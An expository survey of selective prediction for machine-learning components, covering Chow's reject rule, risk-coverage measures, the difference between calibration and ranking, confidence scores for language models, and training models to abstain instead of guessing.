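# Selective prediction and context-conditional reliability estimation for machine-learning components

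## Prediction with the option to abstain: the basic ideas

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model may withhold an output when it is likely to be wrong. The idea goes back to work in the 1950s on reading printed characters, and much of the literature calls it classification with a reject option. Related work on context-conditional reliability estimation assesses how often a model is right under particular conditions, such as fog or a dirty lens, so that the user of an output can adjust how much to rely on it.

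A machine-learning component is a trained model that supplies one output inside a larger system, such as a pedestrian detector in a car. Other parts of the system use that output to decide what to do, such as whether to brake or keep the car's speed. Unless it is designed otherwise, a component returns an answer for every input, even when it is unlikely to be right. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a drawback of standard models, which may be accurate in general but still fail where the classes are hard to tell apart or on inputs very different from their training data.

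Average accuracy on a test set is the share of correct outputs over one particular mix of cases, so it depends on the mix as much as on the component. It is of little help to a car that has to act on a single image at dusk. The car needs the reliability of the component's output for that image, which is the probability that the output is correct given the information the system has about the case. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, hold that in safety-critical uses, estimating when a model errs can matter as much as its average performance. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a driving network that disengages in advance and alerts the human driver.

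### The selective classifier

Selective prediction is usually formalized as a pair of functions (f, g). The predictor f maps an input x to an output f(x). The selection function g(x) is 1 if the system should release that output and 0 if it should abstain. Most designs give each output a numerical confidence score and set g(x) = 1 when the score is at least a threshold θ, and g(x) = 0 otherwise. The score need not be a probability and can be any number that tends to be higher for correct outputs than for incorrect ones.

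Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system accepts the output, or E[g(x)], where E stands for the average over the cases the component meets. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted cases alone:

selective risk = E[loss(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where y is the true answer. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output, selective risk is simply the error rate among accepted outputs.

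Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv illustrate this tradeoff with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without abstention, the network classified about 93.5% of validation images correctly. On held-out test images, its error rate was 4.9% among the 96% accepted at one threshold and 0.9% among the 79% accepted at a stricter one.

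Selective risk or coverage alone can mislead. A system that answers one easy question and declines the rest may have a selective risk of zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, points out that a model with 0.85 accuracy and 5% abstention behaves differently from one with the same accuracy and 40% abstention, and that current leaderboards do not distinguish the two. It recommends reporting the abstention rate next to accuracy, broken down by type of problem.

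### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (C. K. Chow, 1957) treated machine reading of print blurred by worn type and noisy devices as a problem in statistical decision theory, in which the machine should minimize its expected loss. Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), described the optimal rejection rule and derived a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection.

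The rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let a correct answer cost 0, an error cost 1, and an abstention cost d, a number between 0 and 1. For a given input, let p be the probability that the most likely class is the true one. Answering with that class has an expected cost of 1 − p, and answering with any other class costs at least as much. Abstaining costs d whatever the truth is. Answering is therefore no worse than abstaining exactly when 1 − p ≤ d, or

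p ≥ 1 − d.

The expected loss over all inputs is the average of the losses on single inputs, so a rule that chooses the action with the lower loss on each input has the lowest expected loss.

If the loss from abstaining is one fifth of the loss from an error, the system should answer when p is at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same threshold to show that the rule doesn't need an exact value of p, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. With two classes, the likelier one always has a probability of at least one half, so abstaining is never better than answering if its loss is more than half that of an error. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, therefore restrict the threshold to values of one half or more when they set out Chow's rule.

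Some errors are worse than others. For example, missing a pedestrian is worse than braking for a shadow. Franc and colleagues give a general form of the rule that accounts for this difference. It replaces 1 − p with the conditional risk, which is the expected loss of the prediction on this particular input, and the system abstains when that risk exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining.

The cost d is often hard to specify. Franc and colleagues note that errors and rejections may be measured in different physical units, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of disengaging an autopilot. One alternative is to set a target selective risk and maximize coverage subject to it. Another is to fix the coverage, or equivalently the abstention rate, and minimize the risk. Fixing the abstention rate suits cases where the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the declined inputs, as *Binary Classification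 with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes. Chow had already considered a fixed abstention rate in 1957, alongside the version with costs.

Franc and colleagues proved that all these formulations lead to the same kind of rule. The system uses the best available classifier, accepts an output when its conditional risk is below a threshold, and rejects it when the risk is above. If many inputs have a risk exactly at the threshold, the system may have to choose at random which of them to accept. The formulations differ only in the threshold's value.

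The proof that Chow's rule is optimal assumes the true probabilities are known, but a real system has only estimates. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that when those estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported an advantage for this approach on remote-sensing images that combine several sensors. Chow's rule specifies what to do given p, but its derivation does not address the much harder problem of obtaining a trustworthy p.

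### Two reasons to abstain

An output may be unreliable because the case is hard to decide (ambiguity) or because it is unlike the training data (novelty).

Hendrickx and colleagues give two causes of ambiguity. In some regions of the input space the classes overlap, often because the inputs lack information that would separate them. In others the model is of the wrong kind, as when a linear model is used for classes separated by a curved boundary. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Novelty has other causes: no training set covers every situation, sensors break, conditions change after the data are collected, and some people deliberately construct inputs to mislead a classifier. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, mention a medical system whose novelty check withholds predictions for patients younger than those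 in its training data.

The two surveys distinguish ambiguity from novelty in slightly different ways. Ruggieri and Pugnana connect ambiguity with aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that no further knowledge would remove, and novelty with one form of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. In their scheme, the straight line fitted to a curved boundary is an epistemic problem, and the remedy they associate with it is choosing among several models. Hendrickx and colleagues count the same problem as ambiguity.

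For the designer, the more important difference between ambiguity and novelty is how to detect them. A check for ambiguity measures how close a case lies to the boundary between classes. A check for novelty estimates how common such inputs were in training and abstains on the rare ones. Chow's rule handles ambiguity if p is accurate, but on a novel input p is an extrapolation and can be high for no good reason. Fog may cause both problems, because it removes detail from the image and, if the training images were all taken in clear weather, also produces inputs of a kind absent from the training data.

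### Calibration, ranking and context

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a model with confidence score s as perfectly calibrated if

P(output correct | s = t) = t for every t between 0 and 1.

In other words, 80% of all outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct. The definition applies to groups of outputs that share a score, and it does not specify how correct and incorrect outputs are distributed within a group.

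A score's ranking quality is how well it places correct outputs above incorrect ones, regardless of its numerical values. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. The ranking alone determines which outputs remain at a given coverage. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that strictly increasing transformations of the scores do not change selective accuracy. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that if lower-scored predictions never have a smaller expected loss than higher-scored ones, a stricter threshold cannot raise the risk among accepted predictions, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

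Context-conditional reliability is the probability that an output is correct given its context. The context is what the system has recorded about the conditions under which the output arose, such as weather, sensor quality or type of question. A situation is one combination of these values, for example fog at dawn.

A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose a detector processes 100 images, 90 clear and 10 foggy, and is right on 95% of the clear ones and 50% of the foggy ones. On average, 85.5 + 5 = 90.5 of its outputs are correct. The table compares three confidence scores for this detector. The last column gives the Brier score (lower is better), which is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

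| Confidence score | On clear images | On foggy images | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.905 | 0.905 | yes | 0.50 | 0.086 |
| By situation | 0.95 | 0.50 | yes | 0.74 | 0.068 |
| By situation, halved | 0.475 | 0.25 | no | 0.74 | 0.277 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since 90.5% of the outputs that carry it are correct, but it is useless for abstaining because every threshold accepts either all the images or none. With the score by situation, a threshold between 0.50 and 0.95 declines the foggy images and leaves 95% accuracy at 90% coverage. The halved score is badly calibrated but allows the same selection if the threshold is halved too. Without that adjustment, Chow's rule with d = 0.2 declines every image.

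The first two rows also illustrate a warning in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) that the Brier score mixes calibration with the power to separate cases, so a better Brier score does not prove better calibration. Here it improves from 0.086 to 0.068 between two perfectly calibrated scores. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls this difference grouping loss, which arises when cases with the same score have different true probabilities. In the paper's example, a calibrated classifier gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everybody has cancer and another in which 20% do.

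A target for selective risk can also hide a high error rate in fog. Suppose the operator allows at most 8% errors among accepted outputs and wants as much coverage as that permits. Clear images have only 5% errors, so the optimal rule of Franc and colleagues accepts all of them and about 64% of the foggy ones, chosen at random. The 8% limit holds on average over all accepted cases (a marginal guarantee), but the error rate among the accepted foggy images is 50%. A conditional guarantee would have to hold within each situation separately.

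Knowing the situation also has limits. Rabanser and Papernot compare selective classifiers with an ideal ordering that accepts every correct output before any incorrect one. For a detector that is right 90.5% of the time, that ordering would reach 100% accuracy at 90% coverage. Declining the foggy images reaches only 95%, because for every 100 images it rejects five correct outputs in fog and keeps 4.5 errors among the clear images. A weather report doesn't separate correct outputs from errors in the same weather, so the system needs a score that also ranks cases within a situation.

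Estimates by situation also help when the mix of cases changes. If 40 images in 100 are foggy instead of 10, the same detector's overall accuracy drops to 77%, and the constant score of 0.905 becomes far too high. The estimates of 0.95 for clear images and 0.50 for foggy ones still hold, as long as the detector's accuracy in each kind of weather stays the same. It may not, for instance if the new fog is thicker than the old.

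### Four views

Designers disagree mainly about where the estimate of reliability should come from and what the system should do with it. The simplest approach is to put a threshold on the model's own confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its chosen class. Another is to train the model to learn when to abstain along with what to predict. A third is to estimate reliability outside the model, based on how often its outputs are right in each situation. The last approach, which has no fixed name in the literature, is to treat every output as provisional evidence for a later stage or a person to weigh, check or overrule. This is close to learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to hand to a human expert. Ruggieri and Pugnana see a need for something of this kind where abstaining would itself do harm, as in collision detection, and suggest informing the decision maker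 of the uncertainty instead.

These views differ on how finely one can condition reliability estimates on context before each situation has too little data. They also differ on whether an estimate fitted to one set of cases still holds when conditions change or someone deliberately attacks the system, and on what happens to the cases a model declines.

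## Thresholding the model's own confidence, and what calibration adds

Most classifiers already compute a number that can serve as a confidence score. The easiest way to make one abstain is to decline cases whose score falls below a threshold. To accept 80% of cases, a designer runs the model on a sample of typical inputs and sets the threshold so that 80% of the scores lie above it. Setting the coverage this way doesn't require the true answers, although measuring the selective risk does. If the reviewers of declined cases have less time next month, the designer can lower the threshold without retraining the model.

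Coverage in use will differ slightly from the target because the sample is finite. Rabanser and Papernot estimate the deviation as roughly √(c(1 − c)/m) for a target coverage c and a sample of m inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 80%, this is about 1.3 percentage points.

The method also works on models that someone else trained. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, applied it to 523 publicly available networks for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One vision transformer was right on 99% of the images it accepted at 47% coverage and on 95% at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL reached neither accuracy at any coverage. The benefit of adding a threshold depends on how well a network's scores rank its correct outputs above its incorrect ones.

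A threshold works the same way on scores from other sources. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tested six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions, using a score from a separate model that compares each part of a claim with sentences of evidence. Moving one threshold on that score sets the system anywhere from answering everything to answering almost nothing.

### How to compute a confidence score

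For a classifier, the usual score is the maximum softmax probability. The last layer of the network computes one number for each class, called a logit and written z_j for class j. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

The network predicts the class with the largest p_j, and that value is the score. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score is 0.67. The formula does not guarantee that the network is right on 67% of inputs with that score.

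An ensemble bases its score on agreement between several networks. The designer trains, say, five networks of the same design from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. Suppose three of them give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it 0.1. The average is 0.58, which reflects a disagreement that no single network's score would show. Five networks need five times as much training, and five times as much computation on every input, so an ensemble gives up part of what made thresholding attractive. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that requires training only one network, runs that network several times while switching off random parts of it.

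Language models need other scores, because they write an answer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and can phrase the same answer in many ways. Four kinds are common:

- **Answer probability.** The model assigns a probability to each token it writes, given the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which penalizes long answers. Some designs use the lowest token probability instead, or, for multiple-choice questions, the probability of the first answer token.
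- **Self-rating.** A prompt asks the model to state how likely its answer is to be correct. Alternatively, the system shows the model its own answer and reads off the probability it assigns to the word "True".
- **Semantic entropy.** The system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If five answers all agree, the entropy is 0. If four agree and one differs, it is 0.50, and if all five differ it is 1.61 (with natural logarithms). Low entropy counts as high confidence. A related score, self-consistency, is simply the share of answers that agree with the most common one.
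- **Probes on hidden states.** A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the model will be right. It needs labelled examples for its own training but leaves the model unchanged.

These scores also require different levels of access to the model. Verbal self-ratings and repeated sampling work through any chat interface. Answer probability requires token probabilities, which a provider may not release, and a probe requires the model's activations. Repeated sampling also misses consistent errors, since a model that gives the same wrong answer five times has a semantic entropy of zero.

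Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, distinguish two probabilities that these scores can estimate. One is the probability that a given answer is true, written P(True) in the literature. The other is the probability that the model knows the answer at all, written P(IK) for "I know", which a system can estimate before the model writes anything. Estimating P(IK) in advance saves the computation of generating an answer that the system would then withhold.

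### From the risk-coverage curve to a single number

A risk-coverage curve shows a score's selective risk and coverage at every threshold, but curves often cross, and comparing hundreds of models requires a single number. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels from 0 to 1. A lower AURC is better.

AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence score separates correct predictions from errors. Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who acts on model B only when its confidence is 0.6 never makes a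 mistake, whereas an investor using model A cannot tell the 5% of errors from the rest. Yet model A has the better (lower) AURC, 0.05 against 0.23.

A newer measure, AUGRC, multiplies the selective risk by the coverage before taking the area. The product is the share of all cases that the system both accepts and gets wrong. Rabanser and Papernot credit the measure to Traub and colleagues (2024) and explain that it reduces the bias toward low coverage. In AURC, one confident error weighs heavily because at low coverage there are few other accepted outputs to dilute it. For a model with accuracy a, AUGRC comes to

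AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) + (1 − a)²/2.

The formula follows from counting the coverage levels at which each error is accepted, which depends on how many other outputs rank below it. AUGRC and AUROC therefore always give the same ordering of two scores for the same model, whereas AURC can give a different one. Across models, AUGRC still depends on accuracy, and model A also has the better AUGRC.

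Another way to allow for accuracy is to compare a model with an oracle, the ideal ordering from the fog example that accepts all correct outputs first. If a fraction a of all outputs is correct, the oracle's accuracy is 1 up to coverage a. Beyond that, only errors remain, so its accuracy at coverage c falls to a/c. Rabanser and Papernot call the oracle's accuracy minus the model's at coverage c the selective classification gap. Averaged over all coverage levels, this gap equals the excess AURC (E-AURC), which is the model's AURC minus the oracle's AURC.

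| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same confidence for every output | 95% | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| B: higher confidence when right | 40% | 1.00 | 0.233 | 0.180 | 0 |

Model B scores better on both AUROC and E-AURC. Galil and colleagues found that E-AURC is still sensitive to accuracy, and they recommend choosing the measure to suit the task. If an application requires a particular accuracy, the natural measure is the largest coverage at which the system achieves it. EfficientNet-V2-XL has better AURC and overall accuracy than a smaller network, the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But the smaller network exceeds 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, and a user who needs that accuracy can't use EfficientNet-V2-XL at all.

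### How well the scores rank a language model's answers

Recent comparisons find that these scores carry limited information about which answers are correct. On one dataset, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC (0.5 is chance) of 0.68 for answer probability, 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for a probability stated in words. An AUROC of 0.70 means that ranking answers by semantic entropy placed a correct answer above a wrong one about 70% of the time. On another dataset, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.46, which is hard to distinguish from chance given the reported margin of 0.04. The average selective risk on that dataset was about 98%, so very few answers were correct.

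The ranking of the three scores also depends on the measure in the dataset with the higher figures. The stated probability had the worst AUROC but the best AURC, 0.69 against 0.74 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for answer probability, possibly because it does better among the few highest-scored answers, which dominate AURC. Semantic entropy had the best AUROC but the worst calibration error.

Yang and colleagues tested whether such scores can identify the mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, can solve. They counted a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts was correct. They scored each method by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives the solvable and unsolvable groups equal weight. The lowest token probability in a single answer reached 0.76. Self-consistency and semantic entropy, which need five answers, reached 0.78 and 0.75, so the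 extra sampling brought almost no benefit in this test.

Predicting success from the question alone was harder. Methods that needed neither training nor an answer reached at most 0.57. A trained probe on the question reached 0.71, so the model's processing of a question contains information about its chances of success that prompting didn't reveal. Prompting isn't weak for every model. When Yang and colleagues asked models, without further training, to choose between solving a mathematics problem and passing it on, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 but OLMo2-7B, another open model, scored 0.74. Training the model itself for this decision did better than the probe, but at some risk to its ability to solve problems, a trade-off covered under trained abstention.

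### What makes up the gap

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the selective classification gap to five sources:

- **Bayes noise**: some cases are ambiguous, and no classifier could decide them reliably from the input.
- **Approximation error**: the model falls short of the best possible classifier.
- **Ranking error**: the score puts outputs that are likely to be wrong above outputs that are likely to be right.
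- **Statistical noise**: a finite sample gives only an approximate threshold and an approximate accuracy.
- **Other slack**: training stops short of the optimum, or conditions change after training.

Their main theorem states that the gap cannot exceed the sum of these terms, but a simple case contradicts it. Suppose the true label is 1 with probability 0.3 for every input, and a classifier always predicts 1. Its accuracy is 0.3, so the oracle bound at a coverage of 0.3 is 1. The classifier is right on only 30% of any set of inputs that the system accepts, so the gap is 0.7.

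The paper defines Bayes noise as the error rate of the best possible classifier on the accepted inputs, which is 0.3 here. Its approximation term is the average difference between the probability that the classifier is right and the probability that the label is 1. Both are 0.3, so the term is zero. The ranking term is also zero because all inputs are equally good. These three terms sum to 0.3, which is less than half the gap. The remaining terms cannot account for the rest because they vanish with enough data, perfect training and unchanged conditions.

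The longer proof in the paper's appendix doesn't fix this. It drops the difference between the oracle bound and the best accuracy that any ordering of the inputs could achieve, on the ground that the other terms cover it. In the example, this difference is the entire 0.7. The proof also assumes that the classifier is certain to be right on at least a fraction a of all inputs, but the example has no such inputs.

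Measuring the approximation error against the best classifier, which would always answer 0 and be right 70% of the time, makes the inequality true. The approximation term becomes 0.4 and the sum 0.7. But Bayes noise and approximation error then add up to the selective risk, which the gap can never exceed, so the inequality provides no information about ranking. The five terms are better treated as a list of things to check than as quantities to add up.

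They have some experimental support as a checklist. Rabanser and Papernot ran two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 language model on multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the first answer token as the score. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, E-AURC was 0.082 for the larger model and 0.107 for the smaller one. Question difficulty mattered far more than model size. The smaller model's E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that the score is bad, because part of the gap may come from questions that no score could sort.

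### Does calibration improve abstention?

A designer who wants to shrink the gap may consider calibration, because neural networks are often overconfident, or right less often than their scores suggest. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups outputs into bins by confidence, then averages the difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size.

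*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes temperature scaling as arguably the most common remedy. It divides every logit by a single number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax. The designer chooses the T whose probabilities best fit held-out examples, which is usually above 1 for an overconfident network. With T = 2, the logits of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a score of 0.51 instead of 0.67. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that a higher temperature always makes the model more uncertain and never changes the order of the classes within a case. The predictions and accuracy therefore stay the same.

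Abstention depends instead on how the scores rank the cases. A calibration method that applies a strictly increasing function to the scores keeps this ranking, just as halving every score did in the fog example. At a fixed coverage, the system therefore accepts the same cases as before and makes the same errors, whatever the data or model.

A calibration function must be strictly increasing to preserve the full ranking of scores. Isotonic regression, another calibration method, fits a function that never decreases but can be flat in places, and histogram binning gives all scores in an interval the same value. Both can turn different scores into ties, and the system then has to choose among the tied cases at random. Rabanser and Papernot therefore advise against histogram binning for abstention, even though it can improve calibration.

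Temperature scaling with two classes is strictly increasing, because the score depends only on the difference between the two logits. With three or more classes it is not. If r_j is the exponential of the difference between the logit of class j and the largest logit, the score is

s_T = 1 / (1 + Σ r_j^(1/T)),

where the sum runs over all classes except the predicted one. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs. One has logits of −2, −3 and −3, so two rivals follow the leading class at the same distance. The other has logits of 0, −0.1 and −3, with one rival very close and one far behind. At T = 1 the scores are 0.576 and 0.512. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, and the order has reversed. The higher temperature strengthens both rivals of the first input considerably, while the close rival of the second was already almost level with the leading class and had little left to gain.

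Their expectation that such reversals are very rare does not follow from the two scores being equal only at isolated temperatures. Once the temperature passes the point where the scores cross, the order stays reversed until they cross again, if they ever do. The number of pairs that change places depends on how many have a crossing between 1 and the fitted temperature, which has to be found by experiment.

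Experiments seem to conflict on whether calibration helps detect errors. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found most calibration methods useless or harmful for this purpose. They mainly tested methods that change the training, such as mixup, which trains on blends of two images, and label smoothing, which trains toward targets slightly below full certainty. For a ResNet110 network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors fell from 90.8% with ordinary training to 86.9% with mixup and 81.9% with label smoothing, even though mixup reduced the calibration error from 4.1% to 3.0%.

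Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to how these methods reduce overconfidence. The methods lower the average confidence to match the accuracy partly by making the network less confident about correct outputs, so the scores of correct and incorrect outputs overlap more. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, was much less harmful. It cut the calibration error to 1.6% and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 90.7%. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports the same problem for many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

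Galil and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict, but on temperature scaling alone. Temperature scaling improved the AUROC and selective prediction in most cases across their ImageNet networks, and they describe the gain as consistent and large. They also found that ranking and calibration can move in opposite directions as networks grow. In the DLA family of architectures, larger networks ranked better but were worse calibrated, while the reverse was true in the XCiT family.

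Most of the conflict comes from treating different methods as one. Mixup and label smoothing produce a new network with new predictions, so the order-preservation argument never applied to them. Some disagreement remains about temperature scaling itself. Zhu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on validation data slightly worsened error detection, and that even the best temperature for the test data improved it negligibly. The number of classes may explain part of the difference, since an ImageNet network has 999 alternatives to each prediction, which leaves more room for reordering than the 10 or 100 classes of the CIFAR datasets.

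Rabanser and Papernot compared four approaches on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The approaches were the maximum softmax probability, the same score after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (which adjusts uncertain labels during training) and an ensemble of five networks. They tested each approach with three networks of increasing size: a small convolutional network (CNN), ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives the results below. The gap is the average over all coverage levels, and lower is better for both measures.

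| Method | CNN: gap | CNN: ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ResNet-18: ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | WideResNet-50: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

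The result is clearest for the small network, where temperature scaling removed about 94% of the calibration error but hardly changed the gap. The ensemble had a larger calibration error than the temperature-scaled network, yet it reduced the gap by about a quarter. Part of that reduction may come from better predictions, because averaging five networks changes the predictions as well as the scores, and E-AURC is sensitive to accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot saw the same pattern with the smaller Gemma model. Temperature scaling lowered its calibration error but not the gap, while an ensemble lowered both.

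Another experiment suggests that the softmax score omits useful information. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small additional network to predict a ResNet-18's errors from its internal features, much as a probe does. On CIFAR-100, the additional network's advantage over the ResNet's own confidence grew during training, with or without temperature scaling. It had almost no advantage over the ensemble's confidence. They measured the advantage by squared error, which also reflects calibration, but poor calibration alone can hardly explain an advantage that remains after temperature scaling.

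Reordering the cases helps only if the new order is better. The thesis recommends vector scaling, which adjusts the logits of each class separately, as one way to change the order. The paper with Papernot advises against using vector scaling for abstention and cites a 2024 study in which it and histogram binning consistently lowered the AUROC.

### What calibration is good for

When coverage is fixed, only the ranking of the scores matters. Many systems instead set the threshold from the losses assigned to errors and abstentions, and then the scores' numerical values matter a great deal. Suppose a two-class detector's logits differ by 3, which gives a softmax score of 0.95. Suppose also that temperature scaling with T = 2 corrects the score to 0.82, and that such outputs are in fact right 82% of the time. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.1, Chow's rule sets the threshold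 at 0.9. The raw score is above the threshold, so the system answers, with an expected loss of 0.18. The corrected score is below it, so the system abstains, with a loss of 0.1. Calibration improves this decision without changing the ranking of the cases.

A designer with enough labelled cases can try many thresholds on the raw score and keep the one with the lowest total penalty. For a single component with fixed penalties, this works without calibration. But the threshold suits only those penalties. If the penalty for abstaining rises, or another part of the system uses the same output for a different purpose, the designer has to repeat the search. A calibrated score of 0.82 means an error probability of 0.18, so a user who considers abstaining a tenth as bad as an error can decline the output, and one who considers it three tenths as bad can accept it, without a new search.

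Galil and colleagues mention tasks in which the model must always answer and its user needs a well-calibrated probability that the answer is correct. For example, a car's planner may weigh a 5% chance of a pedestrian against the disadvantages of braking. This comparison requires the 5% to be roughly accurate. It isn't enough to know that the model is less confident about this image than about most others.

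A single temperature T may not fully correct miscalibration that varies with conditions. If a detector is overconfident in fog and underconfident in clear weather, fitting T on a mixture of both may bring average confidence close to average accuracy but still give the planner the wrong probability in each condition.

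## Training a model to abstain

A threshold withholds some of a model's answers without changing the model. Other researchers argue that training has to reward abstention as well as correct answers, because a model rewarded only for correct answers learns to answer every question, including those it has little chance of getting right.

### Why a model learns to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and a blank earns none, so guessing is never the worse choice. Most popular tests of language models use the same marking, so a change that makes a model admit uncertainty more often tends to lower its score. Developers choose training data, methods and finished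 models partly by these scores.

The remedy is to penalize errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t).

A confidence threshold t of 0.5 requires an error penalty L of 1, a threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. Ordinary accuracy has L = 0 and t = 0, so abstaining never improves the expected score. The rule is Chow's rule on a different scale. Adding L to every score and dividing by 1 + L gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error, which corresponds to an abstention cost of d = 1 − t.

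A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

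Both papers trace the errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model can infer spelling from many examples, but it can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many similar facts are missing from it. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's rate of false statements about these facts is at least roughly this share, even if the training text contains no errors. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, nevertheless concludes that a model can avoid such falsehoods by abstaining when it is uncertain.

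The 2026 paper also tested the effect of including the scoring rule in the prompt. It used four frontier models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and a simple safeguard, in which each model answered a question twice and the system abstained if the same model judged the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt included the credit for abstaining, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. The models also abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, though not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so never answering would have scored higher.

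This experiment supports the claim about scoring more directly than the claim about training, because the safeguard was an external check on an already trained model and the test involved no further training.

### From SelectiveNet to TruthRL

SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, is an image classifier trained to abstain. It has two main outputs, one for the class and one for whether to accept the prediction. Training minimizes the error on accepted images and adds a penalty if coverage falls below a target. Without that penalty, the network could avoid errors by rejecting nearly everything. A third output classifies every image, so that the network also learns from the images it rejects.

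Deep Gamblers, which Liu and colleagues proposed in the same year, treats classification as a bet. The network divides a stake among the classes and a reserve, which represents abstention. Training maximizes the average logarithm of the wealth after the bet, which is the payoff o times the share placed on the true class, plus the reserve. Keeping the whole stake in reserve is best when no class has a probability above 1/o, so a lower payoff makes the network abstain more often.

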